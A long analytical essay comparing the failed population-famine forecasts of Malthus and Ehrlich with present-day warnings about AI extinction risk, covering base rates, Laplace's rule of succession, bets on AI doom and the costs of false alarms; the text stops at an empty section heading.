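# Malthus and Ehrlich as failed predictions in the debate over AI risk

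## What Malthus and Ehrlich predicted, and what happened

Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English clergyman and economist, and Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026), an American biologist, wrote the two best-known warnings that population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, and Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. Most people who remember either book remember it as a failed prophecy of disaster. Both names now come up regularly in arguments about artificial intelligence. The argument is that clever people have forecast catastrophe before, on what looked like good evidence, and were wrong, so forecasts that AI will destroy humanity will probably fail too.

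Forecasters have names for the parts of this argument. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer can go through the plan and judge whether each step will take as long as the builder thinks. This is the inside view, an estimate from the details and causal story of the case at hand. Or the customer can call the builder's last twenty clients and learn that fifteen of their kitchens were finished late. This is the outside view, an estimate from the record of similar cases. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases to which the customer compares the new one. Fifteen in twenty is the base rate, the share of the class that turned out a given way. The outside view is often more accurate because plans leave out problems nobody foresaw. But its accuracy depends on choosing comparable cases, and those twenty kitchens may be a poor guide for a customer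 with a medieval house.

The argument from Malthus and Ehrlich takes the outside view, using past forecasts of doom as its reference class. The two men made different forecasts, and how much they add to the base rate depends on what each one predicted.

### Malthus's model

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus compared how fast population and food supply could grow. The population of the United States, where food was plentiful and couples married young, had doubled in 25 years, a rate of about 2.8 percent a year. Malthus took this as the growth rate of any unchecked population. He assumed that British farms, under the best possible policy, might increase their output every 25 years by as much food as the whole island produced when he was writing, an allowance he considered absurdly generous. Population would then double every 25 years (1, 2, 4, 8), while food would grow by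 equal steps (1, 2, 3, 4). Malthus put Britain's population at seven million and supposed that it had just enough to eat. After *n* periods of 25 years, there would be 7 × 2ⁿ million people and food for 7 × (1 + *n*) million.

| Years from the start | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
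| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus did not expect 77 million people to have nothing to eat at the end of the century. His sum gives that figure for unchecked growth, and he thought growth never went unchecked for long. He used "checks" to mean whatever keeps population within its food supply. Some checks, such as hunger and pestilence, raise deaths, while others lower births, as when a labourer puts off marrying because he fears seeing his children in rags. Since these checks strengthen as soon as food runs short, the gap shown in the table never develops.

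Malthus expected population to oscillate slowly in real life. Food that used to feed seven million people has to feed seven and a half or eight million. Wages fall because there are too many labourers, food prices rise, and the poor marry later and more of their children die, so population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to plough new land and manure the old. The food supply catches up with the population, the labourer's life becomes tolerable again, families grow, and the cycle starts over. Malthus admitted that the historical evidence for this was thin, and blamed historians for writing almost entirely about the upper classes.

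Malthus attached no date to his argument. The full title of the *Essay* names its targets, the English philosopher William Godwin and the French mathematician Condorcet, who both expected reason and better institutions to improve human life without limit. Malthus replied that misery would weigh almost constantly on much of humanity however people arranged their society. Moynihan, in *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science*, adds that Malthus did not worry about extinction because he was so sure that populations always recover. His forecast, so far as he made one, was that the condition of the poor would never improve both greatly and permanently. That forecast failed because life got better, not because he had predicted a collapse that never came.

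### How well the model fits the past

Malthus's model still has defenders as an account of the centuries before 1800. Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, an economic history of the world, argued that the average person in 1800 lived no better than the average person of 100,000 BC. Life expectancy at birth was the same, at 30 to 35 years. Technology did improve, but Clark put the typical pace well below 0.1 percent a year, slow enough for population growth to absorb every gain. He also argued that because all societies had customs that limited births, most lived above bare subsistence.

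Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, reduced the mechanism to a few lines of algebra. In their model, parents spend a fixed fraction γ of their income *y* on children, each of whom costs ρ to raise, so each adult raises *n* = γ*y*/ρ children. The population is steady when *n* = 1, which means an income of *y* = ρ/γ. That income does not depend on technology. A better plough raises income for a while, but *n* then rises above 1, more workers crowd onto the same land, and income falls back to where it was, with permanently more people per acre.

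If Malthus's model is right, preindustrial societies with better technology or soil should have been more densely populated but no richer. Ashraf and Galor tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Dense populations might themselves speed up invention, so they needed a source of technological difference that population had not caused. They used the number of plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region in prehistory, because regions with many such species took up farming earlier and stayed ahead for millennia. As the model predicts, better technology and land went with much denser populations, while their effect on income was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Income estimates for the year 1 are rough, so the finding on density is more reliable than the lack of a clear effect on income.

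In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025* (2025), a post on his blog ACOUP, the ancient historian Bret Devereaux accepts that Malthus's logic is valid but disputes his premises. He argues that Malthus generalised from a rare period of rapid growth, when death rates had fallen but birth rates had not yet followed. The American figure Malthus used was, if anything, even less typical. Farming societies grew far more slowly, and a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached their population ceiling. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that societies were already caught in a Malthusian trap. The great die-offs also had more to do with trade routes and unfamiliar germs than with hunger. And two societies with the same grain per head can have very different living standards if only one has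 aqueducts, tiled roofs and cheap pottery. The economist DeLong makes a similar distinction in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, arguing that the Malthusian treadmill was real for necessities but not for technology or luxuries.

England's unusually good records partly support both sides. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) plots English wages against population from 1250 onwards. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. This is the mechanism Malthus described, in an economy whose productivity, by the paper's estimate, did not grow before 1600. But it worked very slowly. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and after a plague the population needed more than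 a century to make up half its loss. A society could therefore live well above its long-run standard of living for many generations, which supports most of Devereaux's argument.

Famine probably limited population growth less than Malthus supposed. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) reviews the burial records and concludes that everyday malnutrition and disease did more to keep population down.

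### What changed after 1800

The model assumes that land limits output and that people turn higher income into more surviving children. The first assumption stopped holding, and then the second did. Productivity in England grew by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 and by 5 percent a decade after 1810, according to Bouscasse and colleagues. Steam power also made land matter less, since energy no longer had to come from fields and forests. This growth could still have produced a larger population as poor as before, but birth rates fell, which let the gains of industry raise income per person. Clark calls this fall the Demographic Revolution. It began among the upper classes and spread downwards. Birth rates have since fallen in country after country as people grew richer and better educated, often faster in countries that became rich later.

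Malthus's own arithmetic makes it possible to say which half of the argument went further wrong. For the whole earth he started from a thousand million people, about the true figure in 1800, and calculated that in 225 years unchecked population would multiply 512 times while food multiplied ten times, an increase he thought beyond any possible human exertion. The 225 years are now up. Population has grown about eightfold and people eat better than they did, so food has probably done at least as well as his impossible allowance. His mistake about farming was large. The mistake about families was larger, because he held that nothing could restrain population without misery or vice, and hundreds of millions of couples have since chosen to have two children. (As a clergyman of 1798 he would have counted their contraceptives as vice, but hardly as a disaster.)

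The same change in family size defeated the most exactly dated forecast in this literature. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and found that an exponential, which grows at a constant rate, did not bend sharply enough. The growth rate itself had been rising as numbers rose. A hyperbola fitted well:

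N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *t* is the year and N is the number of people. As *t* approaches 2026.87, which falls on 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. The date was partly a provocation, but the curve reflected a real pattern. According to Ashraf and Galor, Michael Kremer later found that the growth rate of world population had been proportional to its size through human history. More people produced more inventions, which increased the food supply and allowed more children to survive.

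That loop broke at its last step when richer parents began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at around 2 percent a year in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper, and has since dropped below 1 percent. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, not far above the true 6.1 billion, but almost 27 billion for 2020, when the true figure was about 7.8 billion. The date the paper gave for doomsday passed three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

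### Ehrlich's forecasts

Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University, wrote at the peak of that growth and during a food crisis in India. *The Population Bomb* sold more than two million copies and went through 20 reprints by 1971, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and Ehrlich appeared more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show*. Unlike Malthus, he gave dates. He began the prologue with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". The obituary in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, quotes the passage from the 1968 edition; The Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom* has a version that reads "1970s and 1980s". The difference hardly matters, since both decades are long over. It matters more that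 Ehrlich made his prediction unconditional. He wrote that the famines would come whatever crash programmes governments started, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

Ehrlich's remarks of 1970 went further. The science writer Matt Ridley collected several in a hostile obituary, *The battle to feed humanity is over* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026): 100 to 200 million deaths from starvation a year within the decade, a world population cut to about 1.5 billion by 1985, and an even chance that England would not exist in 2000. *Paul Ehrlich's Population Dud*, from the Capital Research Center, a conservative American think tank, adds a CBS interview in which he gave the world 15 years before "the end will come". Critics who repeat these quotations do not always separate forecasts from fiction. Ridley's list also includes a collapse in American life expectancy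 by 1980, which goes back to *Eco-Catastrophe!*, a magazine piece Ehrlich wrote as an imaginary history of the 1970s. The prologue of his book, however, was a forecast, and it is enough to judge him by.

The main source for famine deaths is the World Peace Foundation, a research institute that catalogues every famine since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. Its *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022.

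| Ehrlich's forecast | Outcome | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Fewer than 9 million famine deaths in 1970–2022 | World Peace Foundation |
| A substantial rise in the world death rate | 12 deaths per 1,000 people in 1968, 8 per 1,000 in 2023 | Reason |
| World population of about 1.5 billion by 1985 | 4.85 billion in 1985 | Capital Research Center |
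| Too little food for the people alive | Daily calories per person up by more than a third since the 1960s | Reason |

Human Progress reports in *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* that famines commonly killed more than 10 million people per decade in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and now kill one to two million. Ridley compares 29.7 million deaths in the 1960s with 1.1 million in the 2010s, a fall of about 99 percent after adjusting for population growth. Starting in the 1960s makes the decline look steeper, because most of that decade's deaths came from a single famine in China, which Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused and which ended before Ehrlich wrote.

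The famine death counts are also unreliable for the decades that matter most in judging Ehrlich. World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) describes the estimates for African famines of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s as often no better than those of a century earlier. But even if the true toll since 1970 were three times the recorded one, it would be under 27 million in half a century, while Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of deaths in ten years. A young population does not fully explain the fall in the death rate, because life expectancy, which Reason also reports, rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023. Famine killed as many people in the last five years of the record as in all of the 1990s, but the main causes now are war and governments that block food, not a global food shortage.

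### The Green Revolution

Ehrlich missed a change in farming that had already begun. From the 1940s the American agronomist Norman Borlaug bred wheat in Mexico, and by the early 1960s he had varieties with short, stiff stems. Traditional wheat grows tall, and heavy fertiliser makes its ears so heavy that the plant falls over and rots. Short wheat stays upright, so farmers with fertiliser and irrigation could harvest far more from the same field. In 1966 breeders in the Philippines released a short-stemmed rice, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of Borlaug's seed. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. An American aid official, William Gaud, coined the phrase "green revolution" in March 1968, two months before *The Population Bomb* appeared.

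Ehrlich knew of the new crops but doubted, as others did, that they could spread in time, and India had come close to disaster in 1966 and 1967. But to write that nothing could prevent the famines, he had to be confident that new crops already being planted would fail, and he had no evidence for that. His assumptions about population growth were also going out of date, because the growth rate of world population began to fall at about the time the book came out.

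### The wager

In 1980 Julian Simon, an economist who held that human ingenuity makes resources cheaper in the long run, offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and his colleagues picked five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bet on $200 worth of each, for a notional basket of $1,000. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. By 1990 all five metals had become cheaper after inflation and the basket had lost more than half its value, so in October Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

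The wager is weak evidence for optimism over pessimism, though people retell it as a controlled experiment between the two. Metal prices swing widely, and the bet began in 1980, at the end of a decade of commodity booms. *Luck or Skill?*, a 2010 paper by Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski, found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 60 percent of the other ten-year windows since 1900. Simon may still have been right about the long run, but he was lucky in his decade. Metal prices are also poor evidence about famine. The death rates are far better evidence, and they count against Ehrlich regardless of who won the wager.

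### Ehrlich's defence, and the quarrel over his legacy

Ehrlich never withdrew the book. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and Anne Ehrlich, his wife and uncredited co-author, conceded that the famines had been smaller than they had expected, and gave the Green Revolution most of the credit. They also pointed out that most hunger deaths come from disease and occur outside what historians would call a famine, and that there had been hundreds of millions of such deaths since 1968. They said the book's scenarios had been aids to thought and not predictions, and that its worst fault was too much optimism. In 2023 Ehrlich still wrote that he had made some mistakes "but no basic ones".

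The point about disease is fair, and counting only famine deaths does understate hunger. But the prologue predicted that the death rate would rise, and it fell. That rate includes deaths from every cause, so deaths from hunger-related disease are already counted.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and his obituaries revived the argument over his forecasts. In the Genetic Literacy Project piece, Ridley took particular offence at *The New York Times* for calling them "premature", and answered that they were "radically, completely, spectacularly wrong". Part of the anger was about the compulsory population control that Ehrlich had recommended, but whether the forecasts were premature or wrong is also a question of fact. "Premature" would be fair if population were still growing faster than the food supply and famine had only been delayed. But in more than half of all countries, home to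 over two-thirds of humanity, women now have too few children to replace their parents' generation. Reason cites a United Nations projection that world population will peak at just over 10 billion around 2080 and then decline, and Devereaux notes that farmers can already grow enough food for that many people. War or severe climate damage could still cause a great famine, but Ehrlich predicted one caused by population outgrowing the food supply.

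## How the failed forecasts are used against AI warnings

Critics who cite Ehrlich's record against AI warnings make at least four arguments: that forecasts of doom always fail, that the public is eager to hear them, that charts and models give them authority they haven't earned, and that false alarms do harm. Articles often make several of these arguments without separating them, though evidence for one may not support the others.

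### Forecasts of doom have always failed

James A. Lewis makes the argument most plainly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He places AI in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, claims in the 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people, and a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Bailey, in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists Ehrlich beside the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century.

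The political scientist John Mueller draws the same lesson from forecasts of war rather than population. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he quotes the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that a nuclear world war was coming and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." By Mueller's account, people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and are now alarmed about AI.

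Some of Lewis's examples fit his argument badly. The pandemic arrived within months of the 2019 warning. His death toll of 7 million covers only confirmed cases, while the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war, which never came, posed a real threat to humanity's existence, so a warning isn't necessarily baseless just because the disaster didn't happen.

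The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), a sceptic's blog post, discusses Ehrlich's later claim that civilisation would almost certainly collapse within decades. It argues that his old errors do not make him wrong now but do justify suspicion, because he may still be working from the same false premises. That reason for suspicion is weaker when the new forecast comes from other people with other premises.

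### What a run of failures is worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a run of identical results should move someone who starts with no idea of the odds. Suppose every forecast of catastrophe has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that at the outset all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Values of *p* near zero make such a run likely, so they gain weight with each failure. The average of *p* under the new weights is the chance that the next forecast comes true:

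∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 20 failures and no success, the next forecast has a 1/22 chance of coming true, or about 4.5 percent. After 50 failures, the chance is 1/52, or about 1.9 percent. These odds are low for most purposes but high for extinction. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1.9 percent chance that everyone dies means about 160 million expected deaths.

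Laplace's rule gives a forecast of doom an even chance before any evidence comes in, which is far too high. Someone who started at 1 percent, and gave that guess the same weight that the rule gives its own starting value, would put the chance at 1 in 1,100 after 20 failures. The starting guess largely decides the answer because the record contains no successes.

The rule also treats the failures as independent. But the famine forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s made the same mistakes about farming and birth rates, so several of their failures may provide little more evidence than one. If 20 forecasts amount to five independent cases, the rule gives 1 in 7, or about 14 percent. The 1.9 or 4.5 percent is therefore a starting estimate for someone who knows only that people have issued another warning, and details about AI should then raise or lower it.

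### When the danger is growing

The assumption that every forecast has the same chance of coming true is the hardest to defend if a danger grows over time. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this objection in his essay "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. Alexander concludes that if someone warns that something might happen now and it happens later, the warning does not count as a failed prediction.

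On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to critics who mock AI safety advocates for worrying about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. He argues that a cautious person would worry before models reached the dangerous size, whatever that size is, and would therefore be early several times.

His readers replied that repeated failures must still be some evidence, and one gave a numerical example. Someone who is 99 percent sure that an event will happen in the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely, should be only about 50 percent sure after 990 uneventful days that it will happen in the remaining 10.

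| Days without the event | Chance that it is still coming | Chance that it comes the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |

Belief in the disaster barely falls after early failures but collapses after late ones. The chance that it comes the next day, however, rises fiftyfold, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer days. A person can therefore become less sure that a disaster is coming at all and more worried that it will come tomorrow.

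This arithmetic works only if there is a last day, and there is no agreed one for AI. The drug example also assumes a lethal dose. Almost every drug has one, but, as another reader complained, whether AI has one is the question in dispute. Alexander's argument therefore protects a warning from easy refutation but gives no reason to believe the warning. A reader added that surviving each stage may make the next one safer, because people with slightly weaker AI systems get practice at stopping misuse of stronger ones.

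### The appetite for apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, asks why so many people believed the failed forecasts. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, he writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". He dates the demand to the First World War. The Victorians knew that coal might run out and industry might collapse as a result, but the idea never frightened the general public. After 1918, pundits everywhere expected new weapons to end civilisation.

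In his account, the process usually begins with sound reasoning about an extreme case, such as enough radioactive cobalt to cover the Earth. Some intellectuals then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they carefully label. Journalists, activists and novelists leave out the labels. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse and then loses interest, usually even though no one has refuted the original argument.

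If AI fears are popular because people have an appetite for doom, their popularity is only weak evidence for or against them, since people can want to hear something true. One prediction in Landau-Taylor's own history was partly right. Between the wars, statesmen predicted that bombers would destroy cities and wipe out civilisation. Bombers did destroy cities, but civilisation survived. He also admits that self-replicating nanotechnology and engineered pandemics never became popular doomsday fears, so an appetite for doom alone does not explain which fears spread.

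Landau-Taylor concludes that people should judge each forecast on its technical merits and reject any argument that is missing a critical step. He thinks the case for imminent AI doom is missing steps, but this criticism doesn't depend on Ehrlich's failed predictions.

### Charts and simulations

Ben Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a seminar on forecasting, objects to the forecasters' methods. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he argues that computers give prophets of doom "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". Ehrlich used back-of-the-envelope calculations in 1968. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) backed similar fears with World3, a computer model of population, resources and pollution. Recht puts *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress, in the same tradition. In each case, he argues, someone extends an exponential curve until it ends in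 catastrophe, and the mathematics keeps non-specialists out of the argument.

Landau-Taylor has a similar complaint about Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. Cotra modelled a path she called "relatively unrealistic" because it was simpler to analyse. A precise output can hide a weak assumption, as it did in the doomsday equation of 1960, whose population forecasts were soon far too high.

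But lately, forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The economist Bryan Caplan, who scoffs at AI doom, concedes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. Even a perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do would not show that it will kill anyone. That also depends on what such systems would aim at and whether people could stop them. Recht's criticism is strongest against confident dates. It hardly applies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher behind the best-known case for AI doom, because he argues from how a superhuman mind would pursue its goals and rejects attempts to forecast when one will arrive.

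Recht also calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. That is a reason to doubt the forecasters' independence, but it also weakens the comparison with Ehrlich. Plant breeders and governments were working to prevent the famine he predicted, and nobody was spending trillions to cause it. If Recht is right about the money, the AI trend is more likely to continue than Ehrlich's was.

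### What false alarms cost

A false alarm can itself do harm. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), from Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old panics over new technology, argues that governments took up Ehrlich's ideas, which resulted in "forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China". It predicts that AI fears will do comparable damage, because a pause in research would lead to the deaths of people whom new drugs could have saved. Lewis likewise warns that AI rules could stifle economies and hurt the poor most.

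Power Line quotes the historian Matthew Connelly's figure of more than 8 million sterilisations in India in 1976, many of them forced. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that many Indian states withheld water, ration cards and medical care from people who refused sterilisation, and that China's policy led to a huge number of coerced abortions, possibly 100 million.

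Historians give Ehrlich a smaller part in this than Pessimists Archive does. American pressure on poor countries began before his book. According to a history that the Cato Institute cites, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law in 1966 that made American aid officials press famine-stricken governments to curb their populations in exchange for food. In India the driving force was Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, who thought fewer births would relieve pressure on land and jobs and speed up industrialisation, as Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* recounts. In China the forecasts of disaster came from computer models by Song Jian, a missile scientist, according to C-Fam's *New Book Cites US and UN-Manufactured Scares over Population Growth*, which summarises Connelly's history.

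Connelly traces the population control movement back to the early twentieth century. In *Fatal Mis-Conception*, a commentary on that history, Hayward says the movement was already under way when *The Population Bomb* appeared and that Ehrlich helped push it "into overdrive". That seems about right. Ehrlich publicly favoured sterilisation campaigns and wanted Washington to press other governments to run them. The Conversation notes that he also raised the possibility of compulsion. He did not advocate the brutality that followed, and he denied responsibility for it. But he made coercion easier to defend, and a warning can do harm in that way even when many other people are making the same case.

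However, the harm a remedy does is not enough by itself to reject it. If a disaster has a chance *p* and would do damage *L*, a remedy that reliably prevents it is justified whenever *pL* is greater than the harm *C* that the remedy does. Critics who cite *C* must therefore also show that *p* is small or that the remedy would not work. The size of *C* also depends on the remedy. The harm in India came from quotas and police, and most of it would not have happened under voluntary family planning. Among AI proposals, Yudkowsky's call for governments to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike carries dangers on that scale, but the six-month pause in training that Pessimists Archive also condemns does not.

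### Can an AI warning be proved wrong?

Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, was once an ally of Ehrlich but later lost patience with him. In Pulitzer Center's *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015), Brand asks "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you decide that the reasoning was wrong. Ehrlich answered that timetables mean something "very, very different" to someone in his field. Pessimists Archive puts Brand's question to Yudkowsky and predicts that he will never name a date.

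Eliezer Yudkowsky has so far not given a date for catastrophe, at least as a formal forecast. His central claim is that if someone builds a superhuman AI with anything like current methods, everyone dies. People could refute it by building such a system and surviving, though they would probably argue about whether the system was superhuman enough to count. Until then, continued survival is evidence against predictions that superhuman AI would arrive early, but not against his claim. Ehrlich took a greater risk of being proved wrong when he predicted famines in the 1970s. A conditional warning can still be informative, but a government can't tell from it how long it has to act.

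Other forecasters have given dates. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, with median estimates from 2028 to 2032. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, expected AI to become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years. These forecasts are about when the technology will arrive, and they could come true without anyone dying.

Critics also say that AI safety advocates have already cried wolf. Around the end of 2024, one such advocate asked Twitter users for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. No reply qualified. The advocate thought the most straightforward case of crying wolf was a claim, attributed in one reply to the protest group StopAI, that any model trained with more than 10²³ operations risked causing human extinction. StopAI had reportedly taken the claim off its website, and the advocate could not verify it. Another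 reply cited a 2023 report by The Future Society, a nonprofit, which classed models trained with as few as 10²³ operations as potential threats to humanity if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models of that size without disaster, but the report was proposing rules, which may have been too strict without being a failed prediction. People also cited GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and other everyday misuse.

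The search reached fewer than 10,000 people, mostly sympathetic followers. Landau-Taylor explains the lack of failed predictions less flatteringly, arguing that careful authors speak only of possible scenarios and so are "never publicly proven wrong". The advocate who ran the search answered Brand's question by conceding that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within ten years.

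Mueller thinks probabilities also let forecasters avoid admitting they were wrong. If AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in a decade and everyone survives, he writes, the alarmists can say they were "90 percent right". The joke has a point, since a 10 percent forecast also leads us to expect survival. Surviving the decade would reduce that forecast's odds against a rival forecast of no risk by only a tenth. Russell's forecast had given survival only one chance in four, so its odds fell by three-quarters. Probabilistic forecasts can fail, but it takes longer to find out when the probability is low.

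### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan has bet Yudkowsky that AI will not end the world before 2030. In an ordinary bet, like Simon and Ehrlich's on metal prices, the loser pays at the end, but a pessimist who won a bet on extinction could not collect or spend his winnings. The optimist therefore has to pay first. Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still walking around on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030.

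The bet is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it seems. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. If Caplan could have earned 2 percent elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $129, so the bet was worth taking as long as he put the chance of losing below about 35 percent and trusted Yudkowsky to pay. Yudkowsky could have done better with any loan at a lower rate, because he would not have to repay a bank after the end of the world either. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in the comments by asking whether he would still have to pay his mortgage. Yudkowsky called the bet a half-joking attempt to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets and warned against reading it as a firm forecast.

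In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, paying Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, $250 in return for $500 on the same date as in the first bet. That is an interest rate of at least 19 percent a year, which is high for a loan. Colbourn had already taken €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024, for which he owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He said he mainly wanted to show that he meant what he said. The terms suggest that he did, though he also had trouble getting a bank loan because his income was irregular.

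Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the few years they think are left. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of extinction by 2030. But someone who puts the chance at 10 percent still sees a 90 percent chance of being around when the debt is due.

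## Whether AI warnings belong in the same class

Failed forecasts of famine are evidence against an AI warning only if the two share the features that made the famine forecasts fail. People who take the AI warnings seriously say they don't, and sceptics reply that everyone who predicts doom thinks their own case is special. Comparing the warnings one feature at a time is useful because the differences do not all favour the same side.

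### How many people would die

Yudkowsky warns of human extinction, which neither Malthus nor Ehrlich predicted. Malthus expected misery to keep coming back. Ehrlich expected mass death, but even the 1.5 billion people he foresaw for 1985 would have outnumbered the world population of Malthus's day.

Sceptics can answer that Ehrlich predicted extinction too. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their leaders, quotes a 1969 *New York Times* article by Robert Reinhold in which Ehrlich said that, without extreme luck, "everybody will disappear in a cloud of blue steam in 20 years". In 1970 he gave the world 15 years until "the end", which he defined as "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity". Read literally, these are two failed extinction forecasts. But the blue steam sounds like a figure of speech, and Ehrlich was soon predicting 1.5 billion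 survivors. A sceptic can fairly put both remarks on the list, but they were asides to journalists rather than conclusions he argued for.

Sceptics seldom mention that the difference in severity also helps their case. A forecast of extinction should start from lower odds than a forecast of mass death, because famines, plagues and wars have killed tens of millions of people several times, while nothing has yet killed everyone. The severity of the AI warning is still a reason to care about low odds, since extinction would rule out the recovery that Malthus was sure populations make.

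### Why scarcity corrects itself

Suppose that at today's price people want to buy 10 percent more grain than farmers have to sell, so the price rises. If each 1 percent rise in price makes buyers cut back by 0.3 percent and farmers grow 0.2 percent more, a 20 percent rise closes the gap, because buyers take 6 percent less and farmers grow 4 percent more. Families eat potatoes instead of bread, and farmers feed less grain to cattle. Merchants ship grain in from wherever it is cheap, and farmers plough poorer land and buy more fertiliser. If the price stays high for years, a better seed becomes worth a lot of money, and once bred, it keeps lowering the price long after the shortage ends.

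Births fall too, but slowly, and mostly because people become richer and better educated, not because food is expensive. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* describes birth rates falling decades or more after death rates do, which is too late to help anyone in a famine.

When food is scarce, the poorest buyers cut back by going hungry, and much of the Green Revolution's funding came from foundations and governments rather than from high prices. But every shortage gives millions of people a reason to make the next one smaller. According to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, social scientists distrusted trend projections for this reason, while Ehrlich dismissed every incentive except political ones.

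High prices discourage people from eating scarce grain, but AI risk has no obvious equivalent, since a more capable AI attracts more customers and investment. Invention, which relieved scarcity, is the source of the danger from AI. Prices also would not give early warning. A merchant who foresees a famine can profit by storing grain to sell later, which raises the price before the harvest fails. A trader who correctly foresees extinction earns nothing because no one would be left to collect, which is why Caplan had to pay Yudkowsky in advance when they bet on it.

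### The optimists' version for AI

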